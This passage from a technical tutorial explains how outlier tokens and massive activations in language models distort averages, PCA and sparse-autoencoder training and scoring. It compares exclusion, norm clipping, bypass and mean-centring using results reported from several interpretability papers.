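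The robustness of exclusion depends on the rule used. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) reports that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have a breakdown point of at most 1/(*d* + 1). With 4,096 dimensions, corrupting one token in 4,097 can therefore be enough to make the average arbitrarily wrong. A rule that excludes tokens whose norm exceeds *c* times the median norm avoids this limit. As long as outliers are a minority, the median norm stays within the ordinary range, so no token that passes can have an extremely large norm. However, this rule depends on the scale of each dimension. An outlier dimension with large values at every token can dominate all the norms and hide differences in the other dimensions.

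### Leverage points

A data point has high leverage when its input values are so unusual that it can pull a fitted line or subspace towards itself. For linear regression, SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* defines leverage exactly, as the diagonal of the matrix *H* = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ, where *X* is the table of inputs. With a single input and a line through the origin, a point's leverage is its squared input divided by the sum of all squared inputs. If the input is the norm, the outlier in the example has a leverage of 87.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for each ordinary token.

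High leverage is not always harmful. A good leverage point lies close to the line that fits the other data, and makes the estimate of its slope more precise. A bad leverage point lies far from that line. Suppose a researcher predicts each token's norm at one layer from its norm at the layer before. The ordinary norms rise from 100 to 105, but the outlier stays at 3,000. The least-squares slope through the origin is

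(3,000 × 3,000 + 127 × 100 × 105) / 10,270,000 = 1.006

The regression gives growth of 0.6 per cent, although 127 of the 128 tokens grew by 5 per cent. If the outlier had grown to 3,150, it would have been a good leverage point and the slope would have been 1.05.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates bad leverage with 47 stars in one cluster. For most of them, hotter stars are brighter. Four giant stars are cool but very bright, and they tilt the least-squares line so far that it slopes the wrong way. The line passes close enough to the giants that their residuals, the distances between data and line, are no larger than those of some ordinary stars, so a researcher who looked for outliers only in the residuals would miss them.

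Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In PCA, a good leverage point is far from the other data but within the subspace that fits them. Outlier tokens are usually bad leverage points. Their massive activations are in dimensions with unremarkable values at ordinary tokens, so a subspace fitted to ordinary tokens would mostly miss them.

### Weighting vectors by their length

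*A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2018) provides a common framework for exclusion, norm clipping and reweighting in covariance estimation and PCA. The method subtracts a robust centre from each vector, multiplies the result by a weight that depends only on its length *r*, and computes the covariance. Each version listed here leaves centred vectors shorter than a limit *Q* unchanged.

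| Weight beyond *Q* | Treatment | Length 3,000 becomes, if *Q* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*/*r* | Norm clipping | 100 |
| *Q*²/*r*² | Reweighting | 3.3 |
| Falls steadily to 0 at a second limit | Reweighting, then exclusion | 0, if the second limit is below 3,000 |
| 0 | Exclusion | 0 |

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw set *Q* close to the median length, so their version of exclusion discards almost half the data. In simulations with 10 dimensions and no outliers, norm clipping recovered the shape of the covariance best of the four methods, and exclusion recovered it worst. When 20 per cent of the points were outliers at a single location, norm clipping did badly unless the true variances were equal in all directions. *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis* (2023) similarly recommends norm clipping when precision matters most, and exclusion or redescending weights when robustness does.

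Usually far fewer than 20 per cent of a language model's tokens are outliers, but clipping their norms may still not be enough for PCA. In the example, the outlier still has 0.8 per cent of the sum of squares after clipping at 100, and over many texts that share stays in almost the same direction. If the ordinary tokens' variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each dimension would have about 0.02 per cent, so the outlier direction would still be the first principal component, with about 30 times the variance of any other. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the outlier direction is less likely to come first, but it still could.

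Raymaekers and Rousseeuw proved that weighting by length preserves the principal directions and their order for elliptical distributions, in which points of equal density form ellipses around the centre. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) contains a similar theorem. Tokens that include a cluster of outliers far out on one side are not elliptically distributed, so these theorems don't guarantee that a reweighted PCA of all tokens recovers the directions of the ordinary ones.

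### Clipping entries and clipping the norm

Papers use "clipping" for two operations. Entrywise clipping limits each entry separately, while norm clipping multiplies the whole vector by one number. With a limit of 100, entrywise clipping changes the vector (3,000, 40, 30) to (100, 40, 30), while norm clipping changes it to about (100, 1.3, 1).

| | Vector | Norm | Cosine with the first axis | After RMSNorm |
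|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3,000, 40, 30) | 3,000.4 | 1.00 | (1.73, 0.02, 0.02) |
| Entries clipped | (100, 40, 30) | 111.8 | 0.89 | (1.55, 0.62, 0.46) |
| Norm clipped | (99.99, 1.33, 1.00) | 100.0 | 1.00 | (1.73, 0.02, 0.02) |

Entrywise clipping turns the vector by about 26 degrees. RMSNorm removes length and keeps direction, so the second and third entries of the next block's input would be 27 times larger than usual. Norm clipping changes only the vector's length, so it would not change the block's input.

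Clipping turns the vector further in a real model, where vectors have many more small entries. If the other 4,095 entries have a combined length of 100, clipping the large entry from 3,000 to 100 reduces the cosine from 1.00 to 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

However, norm clipping causes problems as an intervention. It leaves the input unchanged only for the next block, which then adds its usual output to a vector 30 times shorter and can change that vector's direction considerably. Blocks near the end normally cancel the massive activation. If their input still points in nearly the usual direction, they will still add about −3,000 to an entry that is now 100, leaving about −2,900. Replacing the massive activation with its average, as in the previous section's experiments, avoids this.

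Excluding, clipping or reweighting only the saved activations does not affect the model, so the choice among them depends on what the analysis measures. Norm clipping suits calculations that long vectors would otherwise dominate, such as averages and sums of squares. It cannot change the cosine similarity between uncentred vectors, because cosine similarity ignores length. Entrywise clipping can change it, but the clipped vector may point in a direction that never occurs in the model.

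Entrywise methods are better suited to isolated extreme cells. Rousseeuw and Hubert point out that a small share of bad cells can affect most rows of a wide table. If one cell in 5,000, chosen at random, were extreme, about 56 per cent of rows with 4,096 entries would contain at least one, and excluding those rows would discard most of the data. Massive activations are concentrated in a few rows, so excluding those rows loses little data, but row exclusion doesn't correct an outlier dimension.

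### Whether outlier tokens are contamination

Much of robust statistics starts from a contamination model, which describes the observed data as a mixture of clean data and something else:

observed distribution = (1 − ε) × clean distribution + ε × contamination

The goal is to estimate a property of the clean distribution. The textbook chapter says that a researcher first has to specify what the clean data look like, which statistic to estimate, and what kinds of contamination to expect. Without assumptions about the clean data, the researcher can't tell a corrupted point from a genuine one that lies far from the rest.

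This model fits recording errors well, but it doesn't fit outlier tokens. The language model's own weights produce the value of 3,000, in much the same form for every text, as Shi and colleagues found. The activations that the researcher collected are already the language model's true activations, so it is wrong to justify exclusion as a way to recover them.

Exclusion may still be right. The four giant stars were correct observations too, and Rousseeuw and Hubert describe them as members of a different population. A line fitted without them suits a question about ordinary stars, but not one about the whole cluster. Hampel also lists accidentally measuring a member of another population among the reasons for robust methods. So whether an outlier belongs to the population being studied matters more than whether it is an error.

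Outlier tokens differ from giant stars in that they affect the rest of the population. The other stars would have the same temperature and brightness if the giants didn't exist. Ordinary tokens, however, attend to the outlier token, and their vectors change when a researcher removes its massive activations during the computation, as the previous section described. An average over ordinary tokens therefore describes them as they are with the outlier present, not as they would be in a model without one.

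The share of outliers also depends on the length of the texts the researcher collects. If each text has one outlier, the share is 1 in 128 for texts of 128 tokens and 1 in 1,024 for texts of 1,024. An average over all tokens therefore changes with text length even when the values for outlier and ordinary tokens stay the same. The same problem arises with steering vectors.

Excluding the outlier can give a seriously wrong answer to a question about the whole computation. Suppose an engineer wants to store activations as whole numbers from −127 to 127. If the largest entry is 3,000, each step has to cover 23.6 units. If the engineer leaves out the outlier token and finds that all other entries are below 100, a step of 0.8 seems sufficient. But that step would clip the massive activation to about 100, a thirtieth of its size. This is close to setting it to zero, and *Massive Activations in Large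 Language Models* reports that zeroing massive activations ruined LLaMA2-7B's predictions.

Hampel gives a similar warning about incomes. If the goal is to estimate the average income of a whole population, the few very large incomes belong in the calculation, and a robust estimate of the typical income can't replace that average. Robust methods don't apply there, and Hampel recommends paying special attention to the extreme values instead.

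Questions about the whole computation should include the outlier token, even though its value vector is short and adds little to other tokens. The token takes attention that would otherwise go elsewhere, so its effect isn't limited to what it adds. It also contributes to the layer's sum of squares, whatever its function.

### Starting from the target quantity

The first step is to write down the target quantity and which tokens it covers. "The average norm at layer 10" is incomplete, because it could mean 123 or 100 in the example. The table lists some more complete descriptions and the treatment each one implies.

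| Target quantity | Treatment | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average norm of all tokens | None | 122.7 |
| Average norm of ordinary tokens | Exclusion | 100 |
| Norm of a typical token | None, but use the median | 100 |
| Share of the layer's sum of squares at the outlier | None | 87.6% |
| Main directions among ordinary tokens | Exclusion, or redescending weights if there is no gap | Outlier has no weight |
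| Spread of directions, with every token counting equally | Scale all vectors to the same norm | Outlier has 0.8% of the sum of squares |

If the target quantity includes the outlier tokens, the researcher should keep them unchanged. Reporting the outliers and the other tokens separately is often more informative than reporting a combined figure. For example, if one token has a norm of 3,000 and the others have a norm of 100, a mean of 123 doesn't match the norm of any token.

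Exclusion is the best choice when the target quantity concerns only ordinary tokens and the norm plot has a clear gap. It has an exact meaning, completely removes the outliers' influence on the calculation, and gives the same result for any cutoff within the gap. Excluding a BOS token at the start loses no information about the text, but excluding a later full stop may. Hampel advises setting outliers aside and treating them separately instead of throwing them away, which makes it possible to check whether information was lost.

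When there is no clear gap between ordinary and extreme norms, exclusion makes the result depend on small differences. A cutoff of 1,000 keeps a token of norm 999 and drops one of norm 1,001, whereas norm clipping would give them lengths of 999 and 1,000. Redescending weights also avoid the sudden change, but unlike clipping they remove the most extreme tokens. With either method, a low limit biases the result towards kinds of token with short vectors. A limit at the median norm, for example, reduces the influence of half of all tokens.

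Some methods can't skip tokens. For example, a monitor that reads every position while the model runs has to return a value for the first token too. Norm clipping is a reasonable choice for these methods, because it keeps the token and the direction of its activation while limiting its effect on sums and averages. The clipped length has no meaning of its own, since a vector shortened from 3,000 to 300 is neither the model's activation nor an ordinary one. If the result changes substantially between limits of 200 and 500, it can only be interpreted together with the limit used.

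Outlier dimensions need a separate decision, because every treatment of whole tokens leaves them in place. The choice again depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how the model represents a topic should hesitate to remove a dimension that may carry part of that topic at ordinary tokens. Someone comparing the directions of vectors may have good reason to rescale every dimension to the same spread. They should then estimate the spread from ordinary tokens only, or use a robust measure such as the median absolute deviation. Otherwise a single massive activation would inflate the spread of its dimension, and rescaling would shrink that dimension's values almost to zero at all other tokens.

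## Training and scoring sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to minimize squared error and usually score them on it too, so one outlier token can contribute more to that error than all the ordinary tokens in a text. A score that includes outlier tokens may therefore be a poor measure of how well an SAE represents ordinary text. But an SAE trained without those tokens produces arbitrary output on them, which is a problem because the rest of the model depends on them. Outlier dimensions can leave most of an SAE's features permanently inactive.

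### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds *x* from that list. A common version is:

*f* = TopK(ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*))

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Each row of *W* belongs to one feature, and the encoder takes the dot product of that row with *x* − *b* to get the feature's score. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest scores. Each feature also has a direction, which is a column of *D*. The decoder multiplies the directions of the remaining features by their scores and adds up the results. The bias *b* is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and *c* holds one constant for each feature. OpenAI researchers described SAEs of this kind in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* and trained one with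 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than *k* features and others fewer. Other SAEs add a penalty on the sum of the scores (an ℓ1 penalty) to the training loss instead of fixing the number of active features.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared length of *x* − *x̂*, averaged over tokens. The usual score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), depends on the same quantity:

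FVE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

An FVE of 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean, and a negative FVE means it does worse. Researchers also splice the SAE into the language model, replacing *x* with *x̂* as the model runs, and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises.

### How one token can determine the score

In the 128-token example from the previous section, one token has a norm of 3,000 and the other 127 have norms of 100. The table gives the FVE of four hypothetical SAEs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we measure variance from zero instead of the mean.

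| What the SAE explains | FVE on all tokens | FVE on ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outlier | 87.6% | 0% |
| 80% of every ordinary token, nothing of the outlier | 9.9% | 80% |
| The outlier and 50% of every ordinary token | 93.8% | 50% |
| The outlier and 80% of every ordinary token | 97.5% | 80% |

The first SAE scores far higher than the second, even though it is useless for studying ordinary text. The scores of the last two SAEs differ by 30 percentage points on ordinary tokens but by less than 4 overall.

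Real SAEs have the same problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models, mostly at the middle layer. They found that the first principal component, the single direction with the most variance, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. They therefore scored each SAE a second time without that direction. If the direction's share of the variance is *w*, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the two scores have a simple relationship:

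unexplained share outside the main direction ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − *w*)

If *w* is 99 per cent, for example, an overall FVE of 99.8 per cent means an FVE of only 80 per cent outside the main direction. The formula matched Delisle and Tan's measurements to within 0.2 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only 67 per cent of the variance outside the main direction.

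The overall score also depends on text length, because first tokens make up a larger share of shorter texts. Delisle and Tan tested one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths.

| Tokens per text | FVE | FVE outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 512 | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 2,049 | 88.1% | 82.2% |

The SAE appears to get worse on longer texts, although its reconstruction outside the main direction gets slightly better. Two papers that test the same SAE on texts of different lengths could therefore report very different scores.

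Comparing SAEs across models is just as risky. DINOv2, a vision transformer, has a version with registers, which are extra tokens that hold the large values that would otherwise appear in image patches. Delisle and Tan measured an FVE of 98.7 per cent for SAEs on patches in the standard model and 57.2 per cent in the version with registers. Outside the main direction, the scores were 65.7 and 55.9 per cent, so most of the apparent drop came from losing a direction that was easy to reconstruct.

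### What developers do with outlier tokens

Developers of public SAEs treat outlier tokens in different ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes activations from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. Delisle and Tan describe the treatment in several other collections.

| SAEs | Treatment before training |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope | Exclude start, end and padding tokens |
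| Qwen Scope | Exclude activations with extreme norms, cutoff not stated |
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | Subtract the mean of each vector's entries, then scale every vector to the same length |

Excluding tokens by type works only if all the outliers are of those types. On ordinary text, the unexplained share outside the main direction was 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall unexplained share in typical SAEs from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI. The ratio was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, although its developers exclude the same kinds of token. This is probably because Gemma 3 also has massive activations at ordinary words, as earlier sections described.

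Excluding the first position is also unreliable. Delisle and Tan recalculated the main direction's share of the variance with and without that position, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
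| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Excluding the first position solved the problem in GPT-2, and in Llama when the input included its usual BOS token, but hardly helped in Pythia or Qwen. Leaving the BOS token out of Llama's input made the problem worse, because other tokens then became outliers.

In Gemma, the main direction's share fell to 14.9 per cent when Delisle and Tan excluded all special tokens, and to 8.8 per cent when they didn't add a BOS token at all. The BOS token was therefore the outlier, yet removing position 0 often failed to remove it, probably because the software had padded short texts at the front, so that position 0 held padding and the BOS token came later. Checking the token itself is safer than relying on its position.

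A cutoff based on the norm avoids these problems when there is a clear gap between outliers and other tokens. Since Qwen Scope doesn't state its cutoff, Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on its SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8 per cent of tokens. At layer 30, where the outliers are less extreme relative to other tokens, the cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing.

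Developers who want to exclude tokens by position or identity have to do so before shuffling the activations, or save that information, because shuffling separates each vector from its position and token. *Gemma Scope* shuffles activations in groups of about a million before training. *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, which covers seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, also takes its training data from a shuffled store of activations. Chat models make it harder to decide which tokens to exclude, because the markers between turns are special tokens that a researcher may want to study. A norm cutoff would remove only those markers that are outliers.

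Many developers also rescale the activations, but dividing all of them by one number doesn't reduce the outlier's influence. *Gemma Scope* scales activations so that their mean squared norm is 1, then builds the factor into the finished SAE. The example settings in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens library, also normalize activations by an expected average. In the 128-token example, the outlier would still account for 87.6 per cent of the sum of squares after rescaling. The ordinary tokens would also end up with a norm of 0.35 instead of 1, because the outlier raises the average. This can affect training, since an ℓ1 penalty of a given strength suppresses small activations more.

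Scaling each vector to the same length reduces the outlier's influence, but it changes what the score measures. Delisle and Tan compared the unexplained share outside the main direction with the overall unexplained share for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. The first was 1.03 times the second on the rescaled vectors, but 10.9 times on the original ones. Rescaling also doesn't necessarily produce a better SAE. In Delisle and Tan's own training runs on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, it left the error outside the main direction almost unchanged or slightly higher.

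### The cost of excluding outliers from training

An SAE trained without outlier tokens can produce unpredictable outputs on them. The encoder's scores grow in proportion to the norm of its input, so a vector with 30 times the usual norm can produce scores 30 times larger in features learned from ordinary tokens.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect by training SAEs with and without tokens whose activation norm, after subtracting the mean activation, exceeded ten times the median. They then compared the SAEs' errors at ordinary tokens, and the model's prediction loss with each SAE spliced in at every token.

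| Model | Unexplained at ordinary tokens*: trained on all | Trained without outliers | Prediction loss: trained on all | Trained without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.04 | 3.77 |

*Outside the main direction.

Excluding the outliers barely improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens in three models and made it worse in Qwen. The exclusion also made predictions much worse in all four models. In GPT-2, the loss rose enough to more than triple the perplexity. The squared error over all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance in GPT-2 and 6.4 times in Gemma, so returning the mean activation at every token would have given a smaller error.

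Despite these losses, researchers can still use an SAE trained without outliers by splicing it in only at ordinary tokens and keeping the model's own activations at the outliers. The test then covers the kinds of tokens the SAE was trained on, and the attention sinks stay intact. Training and evaluation must use the same exclusion rule, so a paper that publishes an SAE should state the rule exactly.

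Qwen Scope is an example of a misleading mismatch. The table gives Delisle and Tan's results for the Qwen Scope SAEs with 50 active features, both including and excluding tokens whose norm is more than five times the median.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | FVE on all tokens | FVE without the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.1% | 76.0% |
| 18 | 77.5% | 67.1% |
| 30 | 92.6% | 71.6% |

Including the same 0.8 per cent of tokens gives the SAE at layer 7 a very poor score and the one at layer 30 an excellent score. Without these tokens, the layer 7 SAE scores best of the three. Including outliers can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how well the SAE reconstructs tokens that its developers excluded from training.

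### How SAEs reconstruct the outlier direction

Training on all tokens also has a drawback, because some features then mainly reconstruct the outliers, and those features can differ completely between training runs.

Suppose the large component of an outlier token has a length of 3,000. An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature that points in the same direction, or with two features that point 60 degrees away on opposite sides, each with an activation of 3,000. Each of the two contributes 1,500 in the right direction, and their sideways parts, about 2,600 each, cancel out. Both solutions have zero error and stay within the limit of 64 active features, so the TopK loss doesn't favour either. There are infinitely many such solutions.

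If a researcher then switches off one of the two features to see how much it matters, the other's sideways part no longer cancels. The reconstruction is now wrong by 2,600 in a direction unrelated to the outlier. The model's predictions get worse, so the switched-off feature appears very important.

Delisle and Tan found this pattern in SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. In GPT-2, 47 per cent of all features were shared, but only about 5 per cent of the 50 most important ones were. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each important feature caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage that removing the whole feature did, which supports the explanation.

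An ℓ1 penalty should favour the single feature, because its activation is 3,000 while the pair's activations add up to 6,000. In GPT-2, a small penalty raised the recurring share of top-50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, and changed the reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1 per cent.

Another solution, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, removes the main direction from every activation before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other runs.

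| Model | Standard SAE | With bypass | Standard SAE, ignoring features aligned with the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

Bypass also reduced the error outside the main direction, by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. Unlike exclusion, it keeps the outlier tokens intact when the SAE is part of the model. At ordinary tokens in Qwen, bypass left 23.6 per cent unexplained outside the main direction, compared with 34.3 per cent for the SAE trained without outliers.

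The method in the last column of the table leaves out features whose squared cosine with the main direction is at least 0.01. In these models, those were at most 4 per cent of the active features. The method requires no retraining, so it is practical for anyone who wants a list of important features from a published SAE.

Bypass applies to a direction at every token, not just at the outliers. If that direction also carries information at ordinary tokens, as dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B may, the information remains in the reconstruction but no feature represents it. The effect is small when the bypassed direction varies little at ordinary tokens, which a researcher can check by measuring its share of the variance after excluding the outlier tokens.

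### Outlier dimensions and features that never fire

A dead feature is one that never activates on any input, so it wastes space in the SAE. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many dead features to outlier dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant across tokens.

At the start of training the biases are zero, so a feature's score is the product of its weights *w* with the activation *x*. Simon and colleagues split this into two parts, where *μ* is the average activation:

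*w* · *x* = *w* · *μ* + *w* · (*x* − *μ*)

If one dimension is always about 1,000 and a feature gives it a weight of −0.01, that dimension adds about −10 to the feature's score on every token, whatever the text. If the other dimensions, which do vary with the text, together add only between −3 and 3, the score is always negative. ReLU then outputs zero for every token, and the feature receives no gradient that could change its weights. A feature with a weight of +0.01 would instead be active on every token.

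Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by the ratio

γ = ‖*μ*‖ / ‖*σ*‖

where *σ* holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For randomly chosen weights, the constant part of the score is normally distributed across features, and its standard deviation is γ times that of the varying part. Among *N* tokens, the varying part rarely exceeds *C* of its own standard deviations, where *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. A feature is therefore dead if its constant part is below −*C* on that scale, which has the probability

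P(dead) = Φ(−*C*/γ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

If γ is 1, this gives Φ(−4.26), or about 1 feature in 100,000. If γ is 15, roughly its value in the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it gives Φ(−0.28), or 39 per cent. As γ grows, the share approaches 50 per cent, because half the features start with a positive constant part.

TopK kills further features, because those with the largest constant parts win at every token. The formula for these SAEs adds a number *t* inside the brackets:

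P(dead with TopK) ≈ Φ(*t* − *C*/γ)

The value of *t* depends on the share of features that can be active. If 64 out of 8,192 can be active, *t* is 2.42, so a γ of 15 leaves about 98 per cent of features dead. The approximation is accurate only when γ is above about 3.

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead features at the start of training across 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features dead under ReLU and 0.89 for those dead under TopK. They applied LayerNorm to each token's vector before calculating γ, because differences in vector length would otherwise have hidden the outlier dimensions.

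Training can revive dead features, but slowly. A feature whose score is negative on every input can recover only if the bias *b* moves close enough to the mean, which takes longer when the mean is large. In synthetic data with a γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of features were still dead after two million training steps. AuxK, a common remedy that trains inactive features on the remaining error, helped little in the worst cases.

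Starting the bias at the centre of the activations, known as mean-centring, avoids the wait. It reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 83 per cent to almost none in the protein model ESM3, and from 98 to under 5 per cent in AlphaFold3. A mean-centred ESM3 SAE with 2,048 features also had features for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192 features.

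Simon and colleagues recommend centring on the geometric median instead of the mean because it worked better in some models. Outlier tokens may be one reason, since they shift the mean, but this shift should usually have little effect on dead features. In the 128-token example, the shift is equivalent to a γ of about 0.23 for ordinary tokens, which is far too small to cause dead features.

Mean-centring failed in one model, the DNA model Evo1, where 73 per cent of features were still dead at the start. Four of the 4,096 principal components held 99 per cent of the variance, so only features aligned with those four could activate. Whitening, which rescales all principal components to equal variance, left no dead features. But it has a disadvantage in language models with outlier tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside the main direction by 39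 per cent but raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value.

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes how a researcher found an outlier dimension in Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong, after about 80 per cent of the features in its SAEs were dead from the start. The researcher compared a histogram of 300,000 Bird-MAE activation vectors with one from a model known to work well, which revealed a separate cluster of very large values in Bird-MAE. All of them came from one of the 1,024 dimensions, whose values ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The first feed-forward block produced the large value, which had little effect on later layers because their LayerNorm scaled that dimension by nearly zero.

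The researcher solved the problem by recording activations after LayerNorm instead of in the residual stream. This works well for describing what a block receives, but the SAE then reconstructs the normalized input to one block, so its output can't replace the residual stream. Mean-centring would probably have removed most of the constant value and kept the residual stream as the target.

Dead features of this kind are less common in language models. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. γ is still worth checking before training an SAE on an unfamiliar model, because calculating it takes only one batch of activations.

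### Scoring features by direction instead of length

RMSNorm removes a vector's length before the next block reads it, but a standard SAE encoder still responds to that length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that SAEs therefore waste features on detecting long vectors. They propose a different score for each feature:

score = constant × ‖*x*‖ᵃ × cos(*x*, *w*)

The method first subtracts the bias *b* from *x*, and adds a constant for each feature afterwards. The score grows with the vector's length if *a* is 1, as in a standard SAE, and depends only on direction if *a* is 0. Training sets *a*, which settled at 0.26 in the main experiment. At that value, a token whose vector is 30 times longer than another's but has the same direction gets a score only 2.4 times higher. In a second version, each feature has its own *a*. These values averaged 0.08, and none exceeded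 0.5.

The main experiment used 500 million tokens and SAEs with 65,536 features at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The standard SAE and the second version of the new SAE both had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.77. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the single best feature identified a labelled category, such as the language of a text, in eight datasets. Average accuracy was 0.667 for the standard SAE and 0.813 for the new SAE. The difference was much larger than the variation between three training runs.

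They matched features between the two SAEs by comparing the features' directions and the tokens on which they were active. In the standard SAE, 55,789 features had no match, and 86 per cent of their activations were on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. On those tokens, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long and its FVE was −184, while the new SAE's FVE was 0.25.

The FVE of −184 in the longest quarter is hard to reconcile with the overall FVE of 0.77. It means that the squared error in that quarter was 185 times the variance within it. Averaged over all tokens, this error alone would be 185/4, or about 46, times the quarter's variance. An overall FVE of 0.77 means that the error is only 23 per cent of the total variance, so the total variance would have to be at least 200 times the quarter's. Naihin and Stambler do say that the variance within the quarter is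 comparatively small. But a few outlier tokens make it larger than the variance of the whole sample, because they all fall in that quarter.

More likely, the quartile scores include outlier tokens and the overall score doesn't. The tokens that activated the unmatched features had an average norm of 9,689, 48 times the average for all tokens, so the comparison included outliers. Yet the overall FVE of 0.77 is close to the scores for the three shorter quarters (0.74 to 0.78). At the same layer of the same model, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance when all tokens are included. An SAE trained on such data would normally reconstruct that direction first and score far above 0.77, as their Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs did.

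The standard SAE may therefore have had no outlier tokens in its training data. That would explain why its reconstructions are many times too long, since its encoder's scores grow with vector length and it would not have been trained on such long vectors. The published training recipe mentions no filter for BOS tokens or large norms, but that doesn't establish whether outlier tokens were included. An independently trained SAE had a similar score of −136 on the longest quarter, but it followed a similar recipe and could have the same mismatch.

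A mismatch would also affect the count of 55,789 features. Two features matched only if their activations across tokens had a correlation of at least 0.7, and a few very large activations at outlier tokens can dominate a correlation. Two features that respond to the same ordinary words might therefore fail to match. Repeating the comparison without outlier tokens would show how many of the features detect length.

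The higher accuracy is better evidence for the new score, though the reason for it is uncertain. Naihin and Stambler attribute about 87 per cent of the improvement to features that the standard SAE never learned. But in a smaller experiment with 50 million tokens, they also applied the new scoring formula to a trained standard SAE without changing its weights. Accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, close to the 0.766 for an SAE trained with the new formula. Many of the useful features must already have been present in the standard SAE, where the effect of length on the scores made them harder to use. Changing the formula after training can't replace retraining, because it reduced the FVE from 0.71 to 0.60.

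Vector length particularly affects BatchTopK because all tokens in a batch share a limit on active features, so long vectors can leave fewer for other tokens. When each token has its own limit of *k* features, length scales all of a token's scores equally and has much less effect on which features are selected. The improvement was smaller in that case, from 0.731 to 0.802.

Naihin and Stambler also tested whether reweighting the training loss would have the same benefit. They divided each token's loss by the norm of its vector or by the norm squared, so that long vectors had less influence on the weights. Accuracy rose from 0.530 to only 0.532 and 0.536, compared with 0.648 for the new score. Across three versions of the test, reweighting closed between 1.9 and 6.8 per cent of the gap. This is good evidence that reweighting alone doesn't fix the encoder, because the scores remain proportional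 to vector length. It is weaker evidence about reweighting outlier tokens, because the training data may not have contained any.

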